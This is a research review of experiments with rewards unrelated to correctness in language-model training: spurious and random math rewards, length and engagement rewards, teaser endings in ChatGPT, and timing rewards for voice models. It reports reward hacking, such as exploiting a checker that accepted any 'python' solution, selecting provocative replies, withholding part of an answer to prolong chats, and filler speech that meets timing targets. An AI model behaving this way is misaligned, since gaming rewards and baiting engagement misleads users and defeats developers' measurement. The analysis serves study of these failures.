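The optimiser is also imperfect because it learns from a limited number of sampled replies and cannot reinforce a form that never appears in them. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quote. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned to produce it after 40 steps without progress, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, even the 0.5% model would reach 99% according to the formula.

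### How much of training is a choice between existing habits?

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested how much of ordinary training consists of reweighting what the model already does. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits one type of puzzle, but at first the model picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a KL penalty of 0.05, then brought it to at least 95% accuracy on harder puzzles. Models that knew only one method levelled off at around 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards). Most of the gain came from matching the method to the puzzle, and a smaller part from carrying out each method better.

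With a structural reward, the policy would not even learn to match its strategy to the puzzle. A reward for working forwards would encourage the policy to work forwards on every puzzle, including those where working backwards is better.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives an example closer to the derivation. It supplements the usual reward for correct answers with rewards for how a model presents its reasoning, which contain no information about the task. The models' reasoning came to include more steps that a reader could check, and accuracy stayed at the level of standard training. However, the reward for correct answers still supported accuracy, so the result does not show what the extra rewards would do alone.

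### Training on rewards that ignore correctness

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) is the best-known test of rewards that carry no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem the model writes 16 solutions, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Across training runs, they changed only the rule for awarding a point. The table gives the change in score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems on which the model scored 49.4% before training.

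| A solution earns a point if | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| its answer matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it puts something in the box reserved for the final answer | +13.8 |

The reward for filling in the box is strictly structural because it checks only whether the box exists and contains something. Coin flips carry even less information because they are unrelated to the solution. On average they reward all replies equally, so the formula gives π* = π₀ and the policy should not change. Shao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the derivation does not cover their experiment. But they also calculate that random rewards produce an average update of zero in a plain version of the algorithm with no penalty, so the 21 points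 need another explanation.

The gains depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way mostly stayed flat or got worse under the coin-flip, box and wrong-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, the reward for correct answers did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

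### Which habits go with correct answers?

Shao and colleagues found that one habit explains much of the difference between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program mid-solution and then writes what it would output, although the model cannot run code. It did this in 65.0% of solutions before training, and those solutions were correct far more often than the rest. The share rose to 95.6% under coin-flip rewards.

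For each model, we can compare the accuracy of solutions with and without code, then see what happens when a prompt forces the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Solutions with code | Correct with code | Correct without code | Overall | Overall when forced to use code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
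| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |

(For the first model, Shao and colleagues give the accuracy without code as 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.)

The correlation predicts the direction of the change for all four models, but it predicts the size less well. If the content within each form stayed the same, forcing code should bring overall accuracy to the figure in the "correct with code" column, but the two Qwen2.5-Math models scored higher than that and Qwen2.5-7B scored much lower. One likely reason is that the problems on which a model chooses to write code differ from those on which it doesn't.

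Shao and colleagues then rewarded the coding habit directly, giving a point to any solution that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained code, and accuracy rose by at least as much as it had with the prompt. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family gained little. OLMo2-7B-SFT is less accurate when it solves problems in code than in plain language, and the reward for filling in the box lowered its accuracy. When its solutions also had to avoid "python" to earn the reward, accuracy rose by 8.9 points. These results show the effect from the worked example about long replies in real models, with code use correlating positively with accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and negatively in OLMo2-7B-SFT.

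In another setting, rewarding the same word nearly eliminated correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks in which the checker accepted any solution containing "python", right or wrong. The model ended at 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was the opener "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage tracked the advantage the trigger gave multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. This is roughly what one would expect if training reinforces forms it has already sampled. But the fall to 0.6% may involve more than reweighting those forms. If the model's solutions with "python" were more than occasionally right at first, their content must have deteriorated during training, since the reward did nothing to preserve it.

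In Shao and colleagues' experiments, too, content seems to have changed within each form. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had shifted to 95.6% code with its accuracy in each form unchanged, its overall accuracy would have risen from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain under coin-flip rewards. In another run, a solution earned a point only if it matched the wrong answer and did not contain "python". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose as much as it had without the ban on code, although the model's plain-language solutions had started at 28.0% accuracy. If the ban worked, those solutions must have become much more accurate. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up other useful habits, such as repeating itself less. Many of the wrong answers were also close to the right ones, which may have helped.

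With true rewards, by contrast, the share of code first rose, then fell as the model's plain-language solutions became more accurate. A reward for form alone gives the model no reason to make those solutions more accurate.

### Why do random rewards have any effect?

Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO accidentally amplifies a model's existing habits through clipping, a safeguard that stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has grown by more than 20% in one round of updates. A token that starts at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 85% can never reach it, because its limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. With clipping switched off, random rewards brought no reliable gain. The paper's first version left the exact mechanism open, but the revised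 abstract of February 2026 attributes the effect to clipping.

Chen and colleagues disagree. They repeated the experiment with the same settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They estimate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often rose with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues report. Both groups also found that results varied widely between runs, so neither comparison settles the question.

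Their alternative is that strong models benefit because most of their solutions are right anyway. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the push towards correct solutions is lost when coin flips replace true rewards. If n out of G solutions to a problem are correct, the average loss is n(G − n)/G. With 16 solutions, that is 4 if half are correct and only 1.75 if 14 are. But coin flips provide no push on average, so this loss is the entire push that true rewards would have given. A small loss means that the model had little to learn from the problem, and it doesn't explain why accuracy should go up. The loss is also 1.75 when only two solutions are correct.

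The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

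Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete MATH-500 questions from their opening words and give the right answers, while Llama and OLMo could not. They also tracked perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, during training that rewarded wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full texts rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. They also found a group of components inside the Qwen model that they could strengthen or weaken to raise or lower its scores on contaminated tests. On LiveMathBench, which the model had not seen, the gains were marginal.

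Contamination is compatible with amplified habits, since recalling a stored answer is itself a habit that correlates with being correct. Chen and colleagues' Llama result is at most weak evidence against contamination, because they report that the models that Llama version derives from were contaminated too.

Memorisation cannot fully explain these gains. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model can have memorised. They trained snapshots of OLMo-2 saved at successive points in its development. Early snapshots gained almost nothing from random rewards. One later snapshot, saved shortly after the developers had switched to a more select set of training texts, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across all twelve snapshots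 from this later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Chen and colleagues' account also has trouble with this result, because a model that is right 13.5% of the time is hardly strong.

Mao and colleagues also gave two snapshots the same solutions with the same random rewards. When the solutions came from the later snapshot, the later snapshot gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier snapshot, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6, respectively. The quality of the rewarded solutions therefore cannot explain the difference between the snapshots. In the derivation, this difference comes from shared weights, because of which the same nudges to the same replies changed the two networks differently.

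In one test, the training questions were strings of random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model cannot have learned any mathematics from random tokens, so training presumably strengthened a general way of responding to such instructions. However, the 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers.

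Some of the gain may not come from learning. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiment, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without training. If that means percentage points, as it usually does in this group's work, the gain is nearly as large as the one from coin-flip rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one on the original experiment, with official or standardised results. They argue that such papers can understate their models' ability before training. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

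These explanations are largely compatible. The model already had better ways of answering than its default, whether these involved code, recall or just a tidier format, and even an uninformative reward could lead it to use them. It is still unclear how often this happens and why it happens in some runs but not others. Unlike a random reward, a structural reward favours the same form every time, so its effect should depend less on luck and more on whether that form is a good one.

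The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied ones, which for the Qwen model came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They report that training on the narrow set can improve performance if the model already tends to answer correctly, while training on the broad set makes its output more random and degrades its abilities. A chatbot in general use is much closer to the broad case, so the gains in mathematics are a poor guide to how a reward unrelated to correctness would affect it.

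## What do rewards on length and continued conversation reinforce?

Developers can reward a model for the length of its own replies or for what the user sends back. Researchers have tried both, mostly between 2019 and 2023 and on models far weaker than today's.

### Longer replies from the model

Early users of reinforcement learning from human feedback noticed that it made models wordier, and mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement was due to length alone. For each of three tasks, they took a small Llama model that had already learned to imitate example answers and trained it against a learned reward model under a KL penalty. The average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 in chat.

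Singhal and colleagues then sorted the replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If a model has learned to write better replies, its reward should rise even among replies of similar length. This kind of improvement made up 2% of the total gain in reward on general questions, 27% in chat and 53% on technical questions. The 2% figure is based on little data, because few replies from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept reply lengths closer to those before training.

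In the next experiment they threw out the reward model and used only the length of the reply:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for general questions, 250 for technical ones and 120 for chat. The reward is highest at L and falls on both sides, so replies of 78 and 234 tokens to a general question both earn 0.5. Language models, used in place of human judges, then compared each trained model with its starting point on 500 prompts per task. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

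| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 replies, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that only counts tokens did about as well as a reward model fitted to preferences. The judges may like long replies, but the last row limits how much of this result that could explain. Picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only reward did on general questions and in chat, but the judges liked these picks no better than the starting model's ordinary replies.

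That row also fairly tests the derivation for KL-penalised training. Selecting by length shifts probability towards long replies and leaves the mix of content at each length alone, as the ideal policy does. On two of the three tasks this selection achieved almost nothing, so training on the length-only reward must have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition and rambling would take the policy far from its starting point, so adding detail may let it reach the target length with a smaller penalty. The weaker results without the penalty fit this hypothesis. In chat, however, the unpenalised model averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120, so it also scored poorly on its own reward, and something else may have gone wrong in that run.

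These win rates record which reply a judge preferred. They do not show whether the longer answers were more accurate.

The reward models exaggerated a modest preference for longer replies. In the preference data, the longer of two replies was preferred 56% to 63% of the time. But among replies to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Their predictions had low confidence on most training examples, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer reply. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to the reinforcement learning, such as a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty. Some runs failed to learn, and the rest still produced longer replies than the starting model.

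Changing the preference data worked better, at least once. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the technical data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones, the model's replies shrank from 203 tokens before training to 148 after, and the judges preferred them to replies from standard training 57% of the time. On general questions, though, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

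Developers of current products treat excess length as a fault. In the 28 May 2026 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI promises "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" from GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Replies that users answer

Pang and colleagues used their classifiers to test several signals based on the user's response. For each conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one it rated most likely to produce the desired reaction. Because this method involves no reinforcement learning, it shows which of BlenderBot's existing tendencies each signal favours.

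Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. Their instructions described a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies' behaviour, and its labels matched those of Pang and colleagues more than 90% of the time. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Selected for | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
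|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot reply) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| highest probability under BlenderBot | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| user writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| user writes at least 5 joyful words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

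Selecting for any reply gave the most controversial messages and no gain in preference. Selecting for long replies from the user gave the largest gain, but the share of unfriendly messages rose just as much. Selecting for joy gave nearly as large a gain and halved the controversy.

Some of these differences are fairly small. The behaviour percentages come from 200 replies each, so controversy rose from 34 replies to 49 and unfriendliness from 18 to 25. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 6% of the time for controversy and 26% of the time for unfriendliness. The fall in controversy under the joy signal, from 34 to 17, is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time. The −1 for "user replies at all" comes from just 100 comparisons, with 32 wins and 33 losses, which is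 too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Pang and colleagues guess that the classifier favoured controversial and unfriendly messages because these may provoke users into replying. No live user saw the selected replies, so the study does not show that anyone would have responded this way. The classifier could favour such messages even if the chatbot never tried to provoke anyone. If BlenderBot's users had often argued with its more outrageous remarks, a classifier trained on those conversations would learn to score such remarks highly.

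The classifier was also not very accurate, getting 67.8% right on a test with equal numbers of answered and unanswered messages. It gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, and the selected ones 0.999. Tiny differences in score so near the maximum decided which of the 20 candidates was selected, and some of those differences may have had little to do with how real users behave.

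Asking a question is a more obvious way to get an answer, and the share of replies that sought information rose from 32.5% to 47.5% under the "user replies at all" signal. But it rose to 43% when Pang and colleagues picked the most probable candidate without any information about users, so most of the increase may come from picking among 20 candidates rather than from the signal. The evidence that the signal itself had an effect is stronger for the five-word signal, which reached 56%, and for a version that also required the user's message not to be negative, which reached 60%. Both also raised the share of replies that asked something off-topic from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues think slightly irrelevant questions may keep the user engaged, but they did not test this either.

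They also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would send. Their best classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, and they dropped both signals. It seems hard to predict how long a conversation will last from a single reply, so a reward based on total length would be very noisy for any one reply.

### Longer conversations on a companion app

Even a noisy signal can work with enough users. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the company's chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message and a reward model chose one. The reward model had learned from the app's logs to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. Unlike Pang and colleagues,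 Irvine and colleagues then tested the result on live users, who were randomly assigned to a chatbot with or without the reward model.

One experiment compared three versions of the reward model over thirty days. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third combined the two predictions.

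| Reward model predicts that the user | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention is the share of new users who come back on a given day. The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The one that avoided rejected replies barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many additional users. The ranges given by the margins of error for these two retention figures (about 4.5 points either way) do not overlap. Conversation length is therefore an imperfect guide to whether users return, even for a company that wants them to keep talking.

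The abstract reports an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. But the 30.3% gain in retention came with conversations that were only 16.8% longer. The largest increase in length reported in the main text is 54.33%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The 70% may combine two other results. One reward model lengthened conversations by 50.87%, and choosing among 16 candidates instead of four added 13.62%. Compounded, these make about 71%. The paper also has placeholders where some numbers should be, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

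Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement. They did not count questions, controversial remarks or unfinished stories in the replies, so the experiment shows that the selection worked but not how. It also provides no evidence on whether the replies were true or whether users benefited from talking longer.

Two smaller results suggest that conversation length is a poor measure of reply quality. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, although the text was no worse. A reward model that predicted which replies would get four stars, the top rating, changed conversation length by 1.2%, with a margin of error twice that size. However, users gave four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, so that model had little to learn from.

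### Training on one reward at a time

The Chai and BlenderBot experiments chose among replies from a fixed model, but Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) changed the model itself in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and various early neural chatbots, computed several rewards from them, and trained a separate bot on each reward under a KL penalty. Crowdworkers then chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, including overall quality, fluency and empathy.

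| Reward | Quality (out of 7) | Total (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses positive sentiment | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| Bot asks questions | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| User writes more words | 2.11 | 13.70 |
| User's sentiment improves over the conversation | 2.02 | 13.60 |
| Conversation has more turns | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| User votes for the reply | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| User laughs (types "ha") | 1.96 | 12.98 |
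| Reply resembles the user's message | 1.93 | 12.43 |

The bot trained on sentiment came first, ahead of the two bots trained on how much the user wrote or how long the user stayed. This supports Pang and colleagues' finding that joy is a safer signal than a bare reply, but only weakly. The totals have margins of about 1.4 to 1.8 points either way, so the ranges for even the best and worst bots overlap slightly.

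The reward for more turns also shows how much depends on dividing credit among the replies. In a conversation of N turns, turn n earns

N × γ^(N − n)

where γ is a discount factor. If this is the 0.5 that Jaques and colleagues used elsewhere in training, then in an eight-turn conversation the seventh turn earns 4, the sixth earns 2 and the first earns about 0.06. The turns just before the user left get the most credit. Irvine and colleagues did the opposite and labelled the last replies as the unengaging ones, on the theory that they drove the user away. Both teams wanted longer conversations, but their formulas would teach a policy very different lessons from the same transcript.

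The results also depended on whether the bot or the user controlled the rewarded feature. One bot earned half a point for using a question word and another half for a question mark, and it asked plenty of questions. Another bot, trained to make users write more, did not get the most words out of new users and became very polite instead. Jaques and colleagues suspect that they had too little data to teach it how to draw out long messages.

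They also trained bots on a weighted sum of all the rewards except the manual votes. Without a KL penalty, such a bot asked a question on every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with near-nonsense such as "where did you say to me?". Since no part of the reward favored long replies from the bot, their length was probably a symptom of the collapse rather than a way to increase the reward. With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and supportive. They drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the model had before this training, but users did not rate their quality any higher.

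### Is a long conversation good or bad?

Jaques and colleagues took the idea of counting turns from a 2018 paper by Zhou and colleagues on XiaoIce, a social chatbot. More turns per session count as success for a social chatbot. In the TRACE data, by contrast, each extra turn was associated with a lower user rating.

Much of this conflict arises because people want different things from the two kinds of product. Someone who opens a companion app wants the conversation itself, so ending it early gives them less of what they came for. Someone with a broken printer wants the printer to work, and every further message takes up more of their time. People use a general-purpose assistant for both company and repairs, so rewarding either more turns or fewer turns will be wrong for some users.

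The two bodies of evidence also support different kinds of claims. Irvine and colleagues' randomised experiment shows that their reward model caused the longer conversations and better retention. TRACE's coefficient is a correlation, so it does not show that shorter conversations would earn better ratings. Chai's results do not show that longer conversations made companion users more satisfied, because a companion app can lengthen a chat by making it awkward to say goodbye. The findings are therefore compatible, since a company can make conversations longer on purpose even though long conversations with an assistant are often a sign of trouble.

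### Teasers and offers to continue

An assistant can also prolong a conversation by leaving out part of an answer. Pang et al., Irvine et al. and Jaques et al. did not measure whether their rewards favoured unfinished answers. The evidence that deployed assistants do this comes from users' complaints in 2026 and one developer's response to them.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 as an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised better conversational flow with fewer "unnecessary dead ends", which may refer to refusals rather than to how replies end. Later that month the company issued a correction. According to Particle.news (2026), OpenAI told users in the release notes to expect fewer endings with phrases such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe". Users on Reddit and other forums had called these endings annoying and engagement-driven,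 and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised another correction in its next model. It said in *GPT-5.5 Instant*, an announcement SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 5 May, that the model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". In TechRadar's *OpenAI finally fixed the most annoying thing about ChatGPT*, a reviewer found that the model no longer habitually ended replies with such questions, though this is one person's impression after a short trial.

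These statements show that OpenAI regarded the endings as a fault, but not what caused them. A reward for getting another message from the user would favour teasers, but other kinds of training could too. Human raters may like replies that end by offering more help, and a reward model fitted to their ratings could exaggerate that preference, as the reward models of Singhal and colleagues did with length. The model may also have learned the phrasing from advertising and clickbait in its training text.

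The phrases in OpenAI's list also cover two different habits. An assistant may fully explain how to fix a printer and then offer to write down the steps for a colleague, which adds one line for the user to read. Or it may hint at "one setting most people overlook", withholding part of the answer. If the user replies "yes, please", the turn count goes up by the same amount in either case. Telling the two habits apart requires someone to read the conversation and check whether the next reply contains something the first one should have included.

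The difference may show up later in whether people come back. If the forum users who left ChatGPT over its teasers are at all typical, rewarding another message today could drive users away over the following month. Chai's experiment suggests a milder version of this problem, since the reward model that was best at keeping people talking was the worst of the three at bringing them back.

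## What do rewards on pace, topic drift and embedding movement reinforce?

A reward can also depend on how quickly the two sides reply to each other, or on how far each message moves from earlier ones in topic or embedding. Both are harder to turn into a reward than reply length, because a silence or a change of subject can be a good sign in one conversation and a bad sign in another.

### What a text chatbot controls about pace

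A text chatbot can change how long the user waits only by changing how much it writes, including the hidden reasoning that many models produce before answering. At 50 tokens per second, 1,500 tokens of reasoning add 30 seconds. A reward for short delays would therefore train the model to reason less and answer more briefly, even when a question needs more work. In the TRACE data, longer model turns were associated with higher ratings, so a reward fitted to those data would instead favor longer turns, which the policy could produce by padding its answers.

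The user's delay also depends on the reply, since people need time to read. Skim, the rule by Hong and colleagues, flagged the first reply in the printer dialogue, which had 87 characters and which the user answered after 12 seconds. If the policy cut that reply to 70 characters and the user still took 12 seconds, the ratio of seconds to characters would rise from 0.14 to 0.17. This is above the threshold of 0.15, so the reply would pass. A policy could learn to avoid the flag by shortening its replies, without becoming more useful.

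Gooding and Grefenstette found that ratings were especially low when a conversation was both slow and erratic towards the end. They note that absolute timings depend on the model, so a developer who rewarded a fixed pace might have to set a new target whenever the model or hardware changed.

### Why quick replies matter between people

The case for rewarding speed comes from research on human conversation. In a 2022 study by the psychologist Emma Templeton and colleagues, 66 people each talked to ten different partners. The faster people responded to each other, the more connected they felt, according to Dartmouth, Templeton's university. When the researchers changed the gaps in recorded conversations, listeners perceived more connection in the versions with shorter gaps, as Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*.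 People's sense of connection depends on their partner's speed, not their own, according to Chicago Booth, a business school. When the partner is a chatbot, developers and the policy have much control over that speed.

Fast replies are hard for people to fake because gaps under 250 milliseconds leave no time for conscious control. Templeton and colleagues therefore call such gaps an "honest signal" in a summary reprinted in MindBlog's *How fast people respond to each other is a metric of social connection* (2022). Speed is also associated with attention. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* reports that participants whom observers coded as better listeners also answered faster. A chatbot's delay is not evidence of attention, because a developer can set it to almost any value.

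Even between people, a long silence can accompany either more or less connection. For the 2023 study, Templeton and colleagues recorded 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends talking for ten minutes. Participants then watched their recording and rated how connected they had felt from moment to moment. Strangers' ratings fell going into silences of more than two seconds, while friends' ratings rose. Friends also had more of these silences, and theirs more often contained laughter.

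The pace people expect also varies with the type of chatbot. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* cites research suggesting that customers want rapid answers from a service bot, while a moderate delay may make a companion bot seem more human. A single target pace would therefore suit only some products.

### Voice models that learn when to speak

*Timing in Conversation*, a review of the research, notes that people prefer to answer quickly even though this makes their speech less fluent and less well formed. Voice models face the same trade-off between speed and quality. A *full-duplex* model listens and talks at the same time, repeatedly choosing between the next word and silence. Its policy therefore controls timing directly, and a developer can compute a reward from timestamps alone.

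Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, trained the full-duplex model Moshi on a reward of this kind. It multiplies two numbers:

- the share of the model's utterances that overlap the user's speech by at most one second
- the share that begin within one second of the end of the user's last utterance

A model that met everything the user said with a prompt "mm-hm" would earn the maximum of 1.

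Hsiao and colleagues trained the model in two ways. The standard way adjusts the probability of each word the model produced. The other adjusts only the choice between speaking and staying silent. It adds up the model's raw scores for all words, so an update pushes every word's score by the same amount. The relative odds of two words then change only as a side effect of updating shared weights.

| Training | Starts talking in a user's pause | Delay after an interruption | GPT-4o's rating of the replies (out of 5) |
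|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.5% | 1.16 s | 3.89 |
| every word | 70.4% | 0.61 s | 3.25 |
| speech or silence only | 48.6% | 0.99 s | 3.73 |

Standard training made the model faster, but the model also began talking during far more of the user's pauses, and its sentences got worse. When a user suggested discussing exercise routines, it rambled about a friend's dog and kept repeating "you know". Repeated two-word sequences made up 11.7% of its output, against 5.4% with the alternative method. The total reward rose throughout standard training while the interruption score fell, so a developer who watched only the total would have missed the problem.

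The reward was computed without access to the words. At the optimum under a KL penalty, training would not have changed the mix of words at each timing. But the penalty here was very weak (β = 0.001), and the model produced only two samples per prompt, so each update favoured all the words in whichever sample had better timing. Most of these accidental effects on wording should cancel out over many prompts. Filler may be an exception, because a model can start saying "you know" at any moment, so well-timed samples would contain more of it. Nobody has tested this explanation. Hsiao and colleagues suggest instead that the model had to learn timing and wording with the same limited capacity.

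Word-level training does not always do this kind of damage. DuplexPO, the system in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, also adjusts word probabilities, but only in short windows around the moments when a person in a recorded conversation spoke. Its reward for starting a turn is

exp(−τ² / 2σ²)

where τ is how many seconds the model starts before or after the person did, and σ sets the tolerance. With a σ of half a second, a start that is half a second off earns 0.61 and one that is a full second off earns 0.14. Starting too early costs reward just as starting too late does, so the policy cannot gain by always rushing.

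DuplexPO's delay fell from 7.33 seconds before this training to 0.24 seconds, while commercial voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI took between 1.59 and 3.84 seconds on the same test. It cut into the user's speech on 5% of its starts, down from 8%. Scores on all eight tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning rose slightly, for example from 54.9% to 56.2% on one set of spoken multiple-choice questions. Such small gains do not show that learning to time speech improves reasoning, but they are evidence against a serious loss of these abilities. A language model used to compare whole conversations rated DuplexPO above its starting point 76.9% of the time on one set of recordings. Its input included summary statistics about timing, so this is only weak evidence that users would prefer DuplexPO.

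The two projects differ in base model, data and reward, so we can't tell which difference protected DuplexPO's content. *CharDuplex* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It trains voice models to play characters, using two timing rewards alongside scores from a language-model judge. Training without the timing rewards did not meaningfully improve role-play and made turn-taking slightly worse. The timing rewards apparently did not harm content, at least while another reward scored it.

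### Well-timed replies that make no sense

A timing reward gives the top score to a quick reply even if it has nothing to do with the question. In *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a typical failure they call "interruption amnesia", in which the assistant loses track of the conversation after a user cuts in. A timing reward still gives the assistant the top score if it stopped talking at the right moment.

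Their remedy is a reward model that takes both speakers' audio and writes separate assessments of meaning and timing. It then gives a score of 1 if meaning and timing are both acceptable and 0 otherwise, so good timing cannot make up for nonsensical content.

Chen and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio, in three stages. The model first learned to recognise and time events such as overlaps and interruptions. It then learned to imitate 2,670 assessments that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from transcripts and timestamps. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving the right score in the required format. Of the training dialogues, 6,361 were synthetic and 389 were real.

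The table gives the percentage of conversations that each model scored correctly.

| Test set | Size | Dual-axis model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar to training | 273 | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.0 |
| Synthetic, from new sources | 233 | 96.1 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| Synthetic, identifying the type of error | 40 | 85.0 | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| People talking to people | 53 | 86.8 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
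| People talking to AI | 44 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 68.2 |

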